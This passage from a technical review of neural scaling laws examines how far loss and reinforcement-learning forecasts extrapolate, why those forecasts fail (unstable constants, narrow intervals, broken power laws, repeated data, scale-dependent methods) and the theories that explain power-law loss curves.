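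*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that the Chinchilla form predicts larger runs poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows. The same form stayed within 1% in the particle-physics test, but the errors are not directly comparable. The loss on jets falls much more slowly as data is added, which leaves less room for a large percentage error.

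### Errors across many model families

The teams behind all these tests designed their small runs to make predictions. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) tested the method on models that many different teams had trained for other purposes. They collected the losses of 485 models in more than 40 families. Models in a family share a design but differ in size or amount of training. They set aside the largest models in each family, fitted the standard formula to the others, and repeated this with different selections of small runs to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws.

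The best error they typically obtained was about 4%. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%, so the curves were informative. They consider 4% close to the practical limit, because retraining the same model from a different random starting point can change its loss by up to 3.5%. The Farseer runs were much less noisy, which suggests that the limit depends on how carefully the developer controls training.

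A 4% error is small enough for comparing many changes in design or data, which often change the loss by more than that, but too large for judging whether more compute is worth buying. For the invented model with a floor of 1.70, going from 1,000 to 10,000 times the original compute lowers the total loss by only 5%.

Some misses were far larger. Choshen and colleagues tried taking the constants for model size from another family, so that a developer would need fewer new runs. For OLMo, they predicted a model with 7 billion parameters from one with 1 billion to within 1%. But for the largest OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, the error was 37% using models of up to 8.7 billion, 25% using up to 13 billion, and 15% using up to 30 billion.

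Their advice on choosing small runs follows from how much a single bad run can distort the curve:

- Use at least five models. Several small ones can be better than one large one, because an odd result then has less influence.
- Vary the sizes instead of repeating one size with different random starts. This covers both sources of variation at once.
- Include losses from partway through training. They are not fully comparable with final losses, but adding them made the predictions much more accurate.
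- Drop the first 10 billion tokens of each run. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, this cut errors of more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.
- Prefer models close to the target in size, other things being equal. The benefit was neither large nor consistent, and in the Pythia family predictions for a model 34 times larger were still reliable.

A developer with enough money can also train the target model for about 30% of the planned run and extrapolate from there. This avoids extrapolating across model sizes, but the developer spends much of the budget before it has a prediction.

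### Reinforcement learning and curves that level off

Pretraining loss is only one of the things that developers now buy with compute. In reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict the pass rate, the share of a model's answers that are correct. They trained mainly on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems left out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted this curve:

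$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unsettled first 1,500. They continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate closely followed the curve. For Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000, 2.8 times as far. Three repeated runs of the smaller model gave a margin of error of about 0.02 on the curve's ceiling.

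These tests are easier than they appear from the ratios, because both curves were already flattening. For the smaller model, the fitted ceiling was 0.645, the midpoint was about 10,900 GPU-hours and s was 1.70. On this curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore tested a predicted rise in the score of no more than three percentage points. Scout was predicted to go from 90% to 98% of its total gain during its test.

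Near the ceiling, the sigmoid becomes a power law, in which the remaining gap shrinks as compute to the power −s. With s at 1.70, ten times the compute removes 98% of the gap, compared with about 30% of the reducible loss in pretraining with an exponent of 0.15. Continuing the same reinforcement learning run therefore soon brings very little, and further progress has to come from raising the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised it by using a larger model, larger batches or longer answers.

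They chose the sigmoid partly because an ordinary power law gave unstable answers. When they fitted the power law to the smaller model's results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 for both ranges.

The prediction also concerns the later part of a run already under way. The model, the problems and the random start stay the same, whereas a pretraining forecast usually has to carry over to a new and larger model. The prediction works only if training remains stable, and one recipe, based on DeepSeek's method, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of answers the system cuts off for length, because at one batch size training usually broke down when that share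 reached 10% to 15%.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar range. Its predictions were highly reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. A sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted the observed runs very well, because performance usually levels off only late in training. A developer with a short run may therefore be unable to tell at what level performance will plateau, or whether it is close to doing so.

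### How far the successful predictions reach

| Test | Largest run in the fit | Largest run predicted | Ratio | Error for that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | At most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute | Undisclosed | At least 10,000× | No figure |
| Marin, Delphi | About 3 × 10²⁰ operations | 10²³ operations | 300× | Within 0.2% |
| Uslu and colleagues | 3 × 10¹⁸ operations | 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations | 113× | 0.22% |
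| Li, Zheng and colleagues | 6.4 billion parameters | 25.1 billion parameters | 4× in size | 0.47% |
| Choshen and colleagues | Varies by family | Up to 175 billion parameters | Varies | About 4% at best, typically |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B model | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2× | Close match, no percentage |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8× | Close match, no percentage |

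The largest successful pretraining extrapolation with a published error is a factor of 300. GPT-4's was a factor of 10,000, if OpenAI's description is accurate. In reinforcement learning, the tested extrapolations are all less than a factor of about 3.

In the successful pretraining predictions, the researchers kept the model design and data mix the same, chose training settings by a consistent rule, and measured loss the same way throughout. A developer planning a run 100 times larger under those conditions has good reason to expect the loss to fall within about 1% of the prediction. A developer who switches to a new design or dataset needs a new set of small runs to have the same confidence. These results also do not justify a forecast over another ten-thousandfold increase, because the only support for one is a single run with no published error.

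Selective publication probably makes scaling predictions look more accurate than they are. A company has little reason to announce that it mispredicted its most expensive model, and a paper proposing a new formula is unlikely to be published if the formula fails its main test. Averages can also overstate accuracy. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports an average error of 0.15% for models of up to 7 billion parameters, but that average covers new data mixtures as well as larger models, and the largest error was 0.96%.

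The size of this bias is hard to estimate. Teams that tested their own recipes report errors of 0.2% to 0.5% for their largest runs, while Choshen and colleagues typically got errors of 4% at best when predicting other people's models. Better control over training explains some of that gap, and selection may explain some of the rest. Even the collection Choshen and colleagues used leaves out model families whose developers never released the results. Marin addresses the bias directly by registering forecasts in public, where they stay on the record whether or not they come true, but it has done this for only a few large runs so far.

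## How extrapolation fails outside the observed range

A curve that fits the small runs well can still mispredict the loss of a large one, for any of three reasons. The small runs may leave the formula's constants poorly determined. The formula may have the wrong shape. Or the developer may change something between the small runs and the large one that the formula leaves out, such as how often the training text repeats. All three show up as a missed prediction, but they need different fixes. For example, training more small models can help estimate the constants more precisely, but it may never reveal that the curve bends at larger scales.

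### Constants that the runs do not settle

The two fits to the Chinchilla runs show how much a forecast can depend on poorly determined constants. Hoffmann et al. and Besiroglu et al. fitted the same formula to largely the same runs, and their predictions nearly match for a model with a billion parameters. The table extends both fits to Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and then to a model with ten times as many of each, which takes a hundred times the compute.

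| Constants used | Loss at Chinchilla's scale | Further fall | Loss with ten times of each | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.937 | 0.123 | 1.814 | 1.690 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.921 | 0.115 | 1.806 | 1.693 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.974 | 0.088 | 1.886 | 1.817 |

At Chinchilla's scale, the printed constants predict a loss of about 1.94 and the refitted ones about 1.97, a difference of less than 2%. But if compute then increases a hundredfold, the printed constants predict that loss will fall by about 0.12, and the refitted ones by only about 0.09. A developer deciding whether to pay for that increase would expect 40% more improvement using the printed constants than using the refitted ones.

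The two fits differ even more in their floors. The older constants predict that the larger model will reach a loss of about 1.81, which is slightly below the lowest loss any model could reach under the newer fit. The newer floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the data do not rule out the lower loss. That standard error is also about a third of the whole predicted gain.

Li and colleagues found that ordinary choices about which runs to include can greatly change the fitted constants. They refitted the standard formula to the reconstructed Chinchilla data, to the runs from Porian and colleagues, and to their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Dropping the models above about 100 million parameters substantially changed the recommended number of tokens per parameter. When they kept only runs with 18 tokens per parameter or fewer, the fitted law recommended fewer than 18 for budgets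 above 10²² operations, and when they kept only runs with 22 or more, it recommended more than 22.

The fitted constants also depended on where the search for them started. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a search that started from the 2022 constants ended close to them, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a closer fit elsewhere. The 2020 formula from Kaplan and colleagues did worse, giving an optimal training set of a single data point in every variation of the procedure that Li and colleagues tried.

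An extrapolation may be unreliable if the fitted constants, especially the floor, change when the researcher leaves out a few runs. To check whether this affects the prediction, the researcher can refit the formula to many random samples of the runs and predict the planned model's loss from each refit. The spread of those predictions matters more than the spread within the observed range, where the refits may all agree. If the spread is too wide, the most useful extra run is at a scale where the refits disagree. For example, another model with a billion parameters would not help the researcher choose between the two Chinchilla fits. A model of Chinchilla's size would test the difference of about 0.05 between the predictions from the unrounded constants and the refit, provided that the researcher used the same training recipe and test text.

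### Intervals that are too narrow

Most methods for fitting scaling laws produce a single curve with no uncertainty range around it, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025). When researchers do add a range, they usually calculate it by assuming that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a bell curve, and neither assumption is safe far from the data.

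In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested such intervals on simulated results resembling those of Pythia, a family of open language models. At scales beyond the fitted range, nominal 95% intervals covered only 61% of the held-out results. They missed the other 39%, almost eight times the intended 5%.

Their remedy is split conformal prediction, which bases the width of the interval on errors that the curve has actually made. The researcher fits the curve to some of the runs and sets the others aside for calibration. For each of these, the researcher calculates the relative error

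$$s_i = \left|\ln L_i - \ln \hat L_i\right|$$

where Lᵢ is the measured loss and L̂ᵢ the predicted one. With 19 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the researcher sorts the errors and takes the 18th smallest, q. The interval for a new run then stretches from L̂e^(−q) to L̂e^q. The reasoning is a matter of counting. If the new run is like the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order, and in 18 of them it is no larger than q. In the simulation this method covered 89.7% of cases against its target of 90%, using wider intervals.

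The method works with any formula and does not assume that errors follow a bell curve, but the counting argument does require the new run to be like the calibration runs. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling all the runs, including the new one, would not change the probability of any pattern of errors. A much larger run may well break that assumption. If 19 small runs all land within 1% of the curve and the curve is 3% off at the target, the interval will miss however carefully the researcher calibrated it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that conformal intervals do not control extrapolation beyond the range of the calibration data. A developer therefore cannot infer from the good result on simulated data how often the intervals would cover a real model a hundred times larger.

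A developer can get closer to meeting the assumption by calibrating on forecasts that cover a similar distance. The developer fits the curve to the smallest runs, predicts the results of runs with ten times the compute, records the errors, and repeats this further up the range. These errors give a reasonable width for the prediction interval at the next tenfold step, as long as that step resembles the earlier ones. If ordinary intervals miss the larger runs more often than their stated coverage implies, they are too narrow to rely on for the next step.

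### A curve that bends later

A simple power law can't bend: on logarithmic axes its line stays straight for ever. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several straight segments smoothly:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c}\,F_1(x)\,F_2(x)\cdots F_n(x), \qquad F_i(x) = \left[1 + (x/x_i)^{1/w_i}\right]^{-k_i w_i}$$

Here y is the loss or another performance measure, and x is the quantity the developer is scaling up. The constant a is the limit, and b and c describe an ordinary power law. Each factor Fᵢ adds one break at xᵢ, which changes the slope by kᵢ and is sharper when wᵢ is smaller.

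Data from before a sharp break may not reveal it. For example, if a break has kᵢ = 1 and wᵢ = 0.1, its factor at half the scale of the break is 0.9999, so it lowers the reducible loss by only 0.01%. The variation between repeated runs that Choshen and colleagues reported would hide an effect that small. At twice the scale of the break, the factor is 0.50, and the reducible loss is half what the original line predicts.

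Caballero and colleagues tested this limit by training a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, to add four-digit numbers. They used between 144 and 1,008 training examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size to reduce noise. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720. They then simulated having infinitely many runs by generating noiseless points from their fitted formula. Even then, the fit had to include points at 415 examples or more. Repeating small runs therefore can't replace a run near or past the point where improvement speeds up.

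The extra flexibility of a broken power law can improve extrapolation once the fit includes data from around a break. On an existing set of benchmarks, it extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. It can also describe performance that gets worse before it improves, which a simple power law cannot.

Each added break makes a broken power law more flexible, but it also adds three constants to estimate from the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) compared formulas on five published collections of language-model runs, holding out roughly the tenth of each collection that used the most compute. A broken power law with two breaks did worse than the standard formula on all five. On the Chinchilla data, its typical error was about 7%, against 2% for the standard formula. The comparison put the broken law at a disadvantage, because it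 used a single measure of scale that combined model size, data and compute, as is usual, while the standard formula could use size and data separately. Even so, the results give no reason to add breaks to a loss curve that shows none.

A gradual bend gives some warning, because the largest runs all fall on the same side of the fitted curve or the fitted exponent drifts as the researcher drops the smallest runs. Hoffmann and colleagues' data had a slight bend of this kind. Only a larger run can reveal a sharp break, since the smaller runs show no sign of it. Before a hundredfold jump in compute, a developer can train one model at ten times the largest fitted budget. That run will reveal a break in the first tenfold increase but not in the second.

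Researchers seldom report even the easier version of this check, which is to leave the largest runs they already have out of the fit and test the law on them. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 gave a quantified law. Most did not report meaningfully validating the law. Only 19 supplied their analysis code, and only 17 released scores or saved models that would let someone else repeat the fit. Just 13 trained any model above 2 billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely cover.

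None of this shows that pretraining loss is about to depart from its trend. In Marin's test, loss stayed on its curve over a 300-fold increase in compute, and Caballero and colleagues note that loss on text like the training data typically follows a power law, while other measures of performance are harder to predict. But these results are evidence against a break only within the range tested. Infinitely many curves can fit the same results and diverge beyond that range, which is an instance of an old philosophical problem about rival hypotheses.

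### Fresh text runs out

Even with the right formula and accurate constants, a forecast applies only under the conditions of the original runs. In most of the runs behind the standard formula, the model saw each piece of text about once. Larger runs may have to repeat text. *InfoLaw*, a paper from ByteDance, collected 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-duplicates. The larger model in the table above would need 14 trillion. Other languages, books and computer code would supply some of that, but a developer with only this collection would have to train on it almost four times.

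The standard formula does not distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones. D is the number of tokens processed, so training on 14 trillion fresh tokens gives the same predicted loss as training on 3.7 trillion tokens for 3.8 epochs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws both have this limitation.

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a correction. They replaced the number of tokens with an effective number that levels off as the text repeats:

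$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. If R* were 15, four passes would be worth as much as 3.7U fresh tokens, forty passes about 15U, and no number of passes more than 16U. This fits their main finding, which *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises: a few passes lower the loss nearly as much as fresh text would, and the benefit of further passes then drops sharply.

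In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful, although later experiments found that it does become harmful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes models with 300 million parameters trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Their loss fell at first and then rose because the models overfitted, matching the training text so closely that they got worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues had noticed the discrepancy and removed most of the overfitting runs before fitting their formula, so it was based mainly on the range in which repetition still helped.

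*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fitted the standard formula to models that had seen their text once, then used it to predict the results of models that had seen the text many times, counting every repeat as fresh text. Each additional repeat widened the gap between prediction and result by more than the one before. The gap also grew with the size of the model relative to the amount of unique text, which is a particular problem for anyone planning to scale up the model but not the data.

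Repeating training data can make a forecast wrong even if the number of repeats stays the same at every scale. *InfoLaw* sorted web text by quality and trained nine models, from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on each of three mixtures. In the mixture richest in good text, 80% of the training tokens came from the best 5% of the source, so the models saw that part about 16 times. An ordinary power law fitted these runs well but overestimated the performance of larger runs on the same mixture. *InfoLaw* accounts for this by assuming that a larger model learns more from each pass and so exhausts repeated text sooner.

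*InfoLaw* replaces compute with an estimate of the information the model has taken in, which depends on text quality, the number of repeats and model size. Its prediction errors stayed below 1%, but its "loss" is an average calculated from five question-answering tests, so these errors are not directly comparable with those for ordinary text prediction. The law also ranked recipes less reliably than its small errors suggest, with a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and measured losses for 25 new mixtures at a single model size.

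The best data mixture changes with scale. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of source text, *InfoLaw* recommends taking 55% of the training tokens from the best 5% of the text if the run is 300 billion tokens long, but only 40% if it is a trillion. A developer who picks a mixture using short runs may therefore pick the wrong one for a long run.

Bryant and Liu keep unique examples, D, separate from total examples seen, T:

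$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = A\,N^{-a} + B\,T^{-b} + G\,N^{g}\,D^{-d}$$

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The first two terms of h penalize small models and short training. The third penalizes overfitting, and it rises with model size and falls with the amount of unique data. For a fixed supply of text, the formula therefore gives a best model size, above which a model does worse even with unlimited compute. L is the lowest loss reached at any point in training. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) also recommends using the lowest loss, because it varies less with the training settings than the whole learning curve does.

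This formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of Bryant and Liu's 18 held-out tests, but runs with repeated text remained hard to predict. Muennighoff and colleagues' collection is the only public set of language-model runs with repeated data. On the runs in it that used the most compute, the new formula's typical error was about 6%, compared with about 8% for the 2023 correction and about 9% for the standard formula. On the Chinchilla data, where text barely repeats, the new formula's error was under 1%.

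A developer can anticipate this failure by comparing the number of tokens the planned run needs with the number of unique tokens available. To measure the effect, the developer can limit the text available to the small runs so that they repeat it as often as the large run will. *InfoLaw* used this method. The test has to cover several model sizes, since a single size would not show that repetition hurts larger models more.

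### Methods whose benefit depends on scale

Developers also change their methods between generations of models. If a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, it shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope, and a few small runs are enough to measure the shift. Other methods are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only about 10% of compute at 10²⁰ operations but is four times as efficient as an ordinary design at 10²⁵.

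Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a real case. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. If both designs follow power laws in compute, with exponents γ for the Transformer and a smaller γ′ for the LSTM, the ratio at a reducible loss of R is

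$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{Transformer}}} \propto R^{-(1/\gamma' - 1/\gamma)}$$

Based on the two measurements, the difference in brackets is about 4.2, so cutting the reducible loss by another 10% would multiply the Transformer's advantage by about 1.6.

Most new methods did not change the slope of the scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues removed four later improvements from a modern Transformer and found nearly the same slope as before. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so any figure for a large model is an extrapolation. They estimate that better methods had made training about 3,360 times as efficient by 2023, relative to an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to Transformers and from replacing the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data with the 2022 rule. The benefit of both changes grows with compute.

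Methods whose benefits depend on scale can make a forecast too pessimistic or too optimistic. If a developer adopts a method with a steeper scaling curve, a forecast from the old curve will be too pessimistic. A developer who tests that method only on small models may see little benefit and discard it. A forecast that extends the past rate of improvement in methods will be too optimistic if compute stops growing, because part of that improvement came from growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a reason to expect less of a slowdown. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and with a fixed budget they might look for methods that make better use of small ones.

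If a new method's advantage over the old one changes between the smallest and largest test models, this suggests that the gain depends on scale. Developers can check by training both methods at several scales and fitting a separate curve to each, since a comparison at one scale cannot distinguish a sideways shift from a steeper slope. Davidson suggests that developers who have already moved on to a larger model also train the new method with last year's compute. In his invented figures, a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations matches what the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to reach, a gain of about 3.3 times. With last year's 10²⁵ operations, the new methods match what the old ones would have done with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. The difference between the two gains is the part that depended on the extra compute.

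## Theories of why loss falls as a power law

The only reason to expect a scaling law to hold beyond the largest run that has tested it is that it fit the earlier runs. A theory could add an independent reason if it derived the exponent from something researchers can measure without training a series of models. It might also explain where the power law must end. Physicists and computer scientists have proposed several such theories since 2020, but nearly all explain exponents that someone had already measured.

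### Data with few dimensions

One account treats training as the approximation of a smooth function. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, begin with a quantity that depends on d inputs, each between 0 and 1, so that every possible input is a point in a d-dimensional cube. A model with N parameters can cut the cube into about N smaller cubes and fit a simple function inside each one. The exponent then follows in four steps:

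1. If the small cubes have sides of length s, then N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d).
2. A linear function inside a small cube misses a smooth function by an amount proportional to s².
3. The squared error is therefore proportional to s⁴. The loss for next-token prediction, measured above its floor, behaves the same way.
4. Substituting for s makes the reducible loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

Halving the sides of the cubes cuts the reducible loss to a sixteenth but takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the exponent a is 4/d. Halving them takes 4 times as many parameters in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as many in fifty.

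For real data, d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data vary. Photographs of an object on a turntable may each have thousands of pixels, but their intrinsic dimension is one if only the angle changes. Sharma and Kaplan estimate intrinsic dimension from a trained model's internal activity, by comparing the distances between each data point and its nearest neighbours.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to training data. With D examples, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent also depends on 1/d. The paper's theorems only put an upper limit on the loss, which can fall faster if the function has a simple structure. For the same reason, Sharma and Kaplan expect a to be at least 4/d.

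The theory did well on artificial data. When Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 inputs, 4/a was close to the measured dimension. The two also matched for a simple classifier of small photographs, but Bahri and colleagues found the relationship "less clear" on standard image collections.

Before the theory was tested on language, Kaplan and colleagues had already measured an exponent of 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 inside a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. A dimension of 90 implies an exponent of at least 0.044, so the result is consistent with the theory, but that bound would be little use for planning. Halving the reducible loss takes about 6 million times the parameters if the exponent is 0.044, and about 9,000 times if it is 0.076. The dimension estimate is also unreliable, because the method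 works poorly above about 20 dimensions and gave only about 7 for tokens from a single passage.

The mismatch may be worse than those figures show. The 0.076 comes from a formula with no floor, but the cube argument applies to loss above the floor. The refitted Chinchilla formula includes a floor, and its exponent of 0.348 implies only about 11 dimensions.

### Skills in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns many separate facts and skills, such as how to continue a numbered list. The model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

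Suppose that a randomly chosen token requires the skill of rank k with probability k^(−(a+1))/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose also that lacking the skill adds a fixed amount c to the loss on that token. After the model has learned the first n skills, the loss still to be removed is the sum over all the others:

$$R(n) = \sum_{k>n} \frac{c}{Z}\,k^{-(a+1)} \approx \frac{c}{Z}\int_n^\infty k^{-(a+1)}\,dk = \frac{c}{aZ}\,n^{-a}$$

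Adding up the rarer skills reduces the size of the exponent by one. For example, if use falls with rank as k^(−1.3), the remaining loss falls as n^(−0.3).

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so a is also the exponent for model size. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model must see some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. The number of examples of skill n in the training data is proportional to D × n^(−(a+1)), so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(a+1)). The data exponent b is then a/(a+1), which is always smaller than a. In the simplest form of the data-dimension account, the two exponents are equal.

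The Chinchilla constants can help distinguish between these predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues' value for a was about 0.34, from which the skill account predicts a b of 0.25. Their fitted b was 0.28. Michaud and colleagues noted that this was slightly closer to their prediction than to equality, but they considered the evidence across studies too messy to settle the matter. The corrected constants are closer to equality. With a at 0.348, the skill account predicts a b of 0.258, but the refit gave 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skill account also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, though it predicts the one for parameters accurately.

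Michaud and colleagues first tested their theory on an artificial problem made up of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task fairly abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. Even on this problem, the loss fell faster with training steps than the theory predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29.

They then looked for skills in the Pythia language models. Across the six smallest models they used, loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the seventh because it broke the trend. This exponent implies that a log-log plot of skill frequency against rank should have a slope of −1.083. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. One group consisted of tokens that continued a numerical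 sequence.

The sizes of these groups fell with a slope of −1.24, which the researchers considered uncertain by at least 0.2. With an uncertainty of 0.2, a could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would take about 5 times the parameters if a is 0.44, and more than 30 million times if a is 0.04. The result is compatible with the theory, but also with almost any other scaling law for language. In the artificial problem, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

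Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that models learn everything in discrete pieces. Predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes, which fits the theory only if most tokens depend on many skills.

### A list of skills that ends

The derivation assumes an endless list of skills. If the list ends at rank K, the sum stops there too:

$$R(n) \approx \frac{c}{aZ}\left(n^{-a} - K^{-a}\right)$$

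The table compares the two cases with a = 0.3. Losses are scaled so that the loss for the endless list is 1.00 when the model has learned K/1,000 skills. The local exponent is the steepness of the loss curve at that point on logarithmic axes.

| Skills learned | Loss left, endless list | Loss left, list ending at K | Local exponent, list ending at K |
|---|---|---|---|
| K/1,000 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
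| K/100 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| K/10 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| K/2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.60 |
| K | 0.13 | 0 | None |

As n approaches K, the curve bends downwards, so progress appears to speed up. At K the model has learned every skill, so improvement stops.

A developer could not predict this bend from runs below K, however many they trained, because it is visible only to someone who knows the true floor. Subtracting the constant K^(−a) has the same effect on the curve as lowering the floor, so the standard formula fits the finite list just as well as the endless one, but with a floor that is too low. If the true floor were 1.70, the fitted floor would be 1.57. For a model with room for ten times as many skills as the list contains, the fitted curve would predict a loss of 1.64, but the actual loss would be 1.70.

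### A solvable model with a known end

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a model simple enough for them to calculate its average loss. Their artificial data have M hidden features, and the variance of the feature of rank i falls as i^(−(1+a)). They chose this pattern because they had found a similar one in photographs and in text from Wikipedia. The model receives N random mixtures of the hidden features and learns to predict a target from D examples by linear regression. With the best protection against overfitting, and with N and D below M, this formula closely fitted their simulations:

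$$L = L_0\left[\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{D}\right)^{a} - \left(\frac{1}{M}\right)^{a}\right]$$

L₀ is a constant. The best plan is to increase N and D at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues also found. The last term plays the same role as K^(−a) in the finite list of skills.

Once D reaches M, the loss depends on whether the training examples contain random errors. Without errors, a model with more than M features has enough information to recover every hidden feature, and its loss drops to zero. With errors, the loss keeps falling, but in proportion to 1/D. That is slower than before if the earlier exponent a was above 1, and faster if a was below 1, as it is in the fits to language models. In Maloney and colleagues' model, loss can therefore keep falling after the original power law ends, but they are unsure whether their assumption about random errors suits text prediction. Their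 model also uses fixed features, while a language model learns its own.

They saw no effect of a finite M in the language models of 2022 and suggested measuring M by fitting their formula to larger models. That would be difficult because the floor, which is zero in their simulations, is unknown for text, so a fit would absorb M into the floor just as it absorbs K.

Knowing the exponent would not help to find M either. In the simulated data, the intrinsic dimension varied with 1/a but did not change with M, so even with a perfect measurement of the intrinsic dimension of text, we would still not know where the power law ends.

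### Power laws from other causes

The data-dimension and skill-frequency accounts can both be true. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives each as a limiting case of a single model, in which the process with the smaller exponent determines how fast loss falls.

Both accounts trace the exponent to the structure of the data, and the skill account also needs the data to contain a power law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether a power law in the data is necessary. They joined 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 links, generated walks along the links, and trained small Transformers to predict the next point in a walk. Neither the links nor the walks followed a power law, but the loss did, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. When they trained models on increasingly simplified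 versions of language, the parameter exponent changed steadily while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. The data can therefore influence an exponent without being the source of the power law.

The power law may also come from how a model stores information. Models can represent more features than their width, the number of values in their internal state, by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a model with little overlap leaves out the rarer features, and its loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. With strong overlap, the loss is close to a power law regardless of the frequencies. Randomly oriented features interfere with one another by an average amount proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, so the predicted exponent for width is 1 unless the frequencies fall steeply.

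Open language models had an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, but the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that this near match does not identify the mechanism. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes another part of the loss to depth, because the layers reduce error mainly by averaging.

These mechanisms are varied, which makes power laws less surprising and gives some reason to expect one in a new setting. It also means that a power law in the loss is not enough to identify the mechanism that produced it, and the mechanisms would stop producing power laws at different points.

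### An exponent calculated from text

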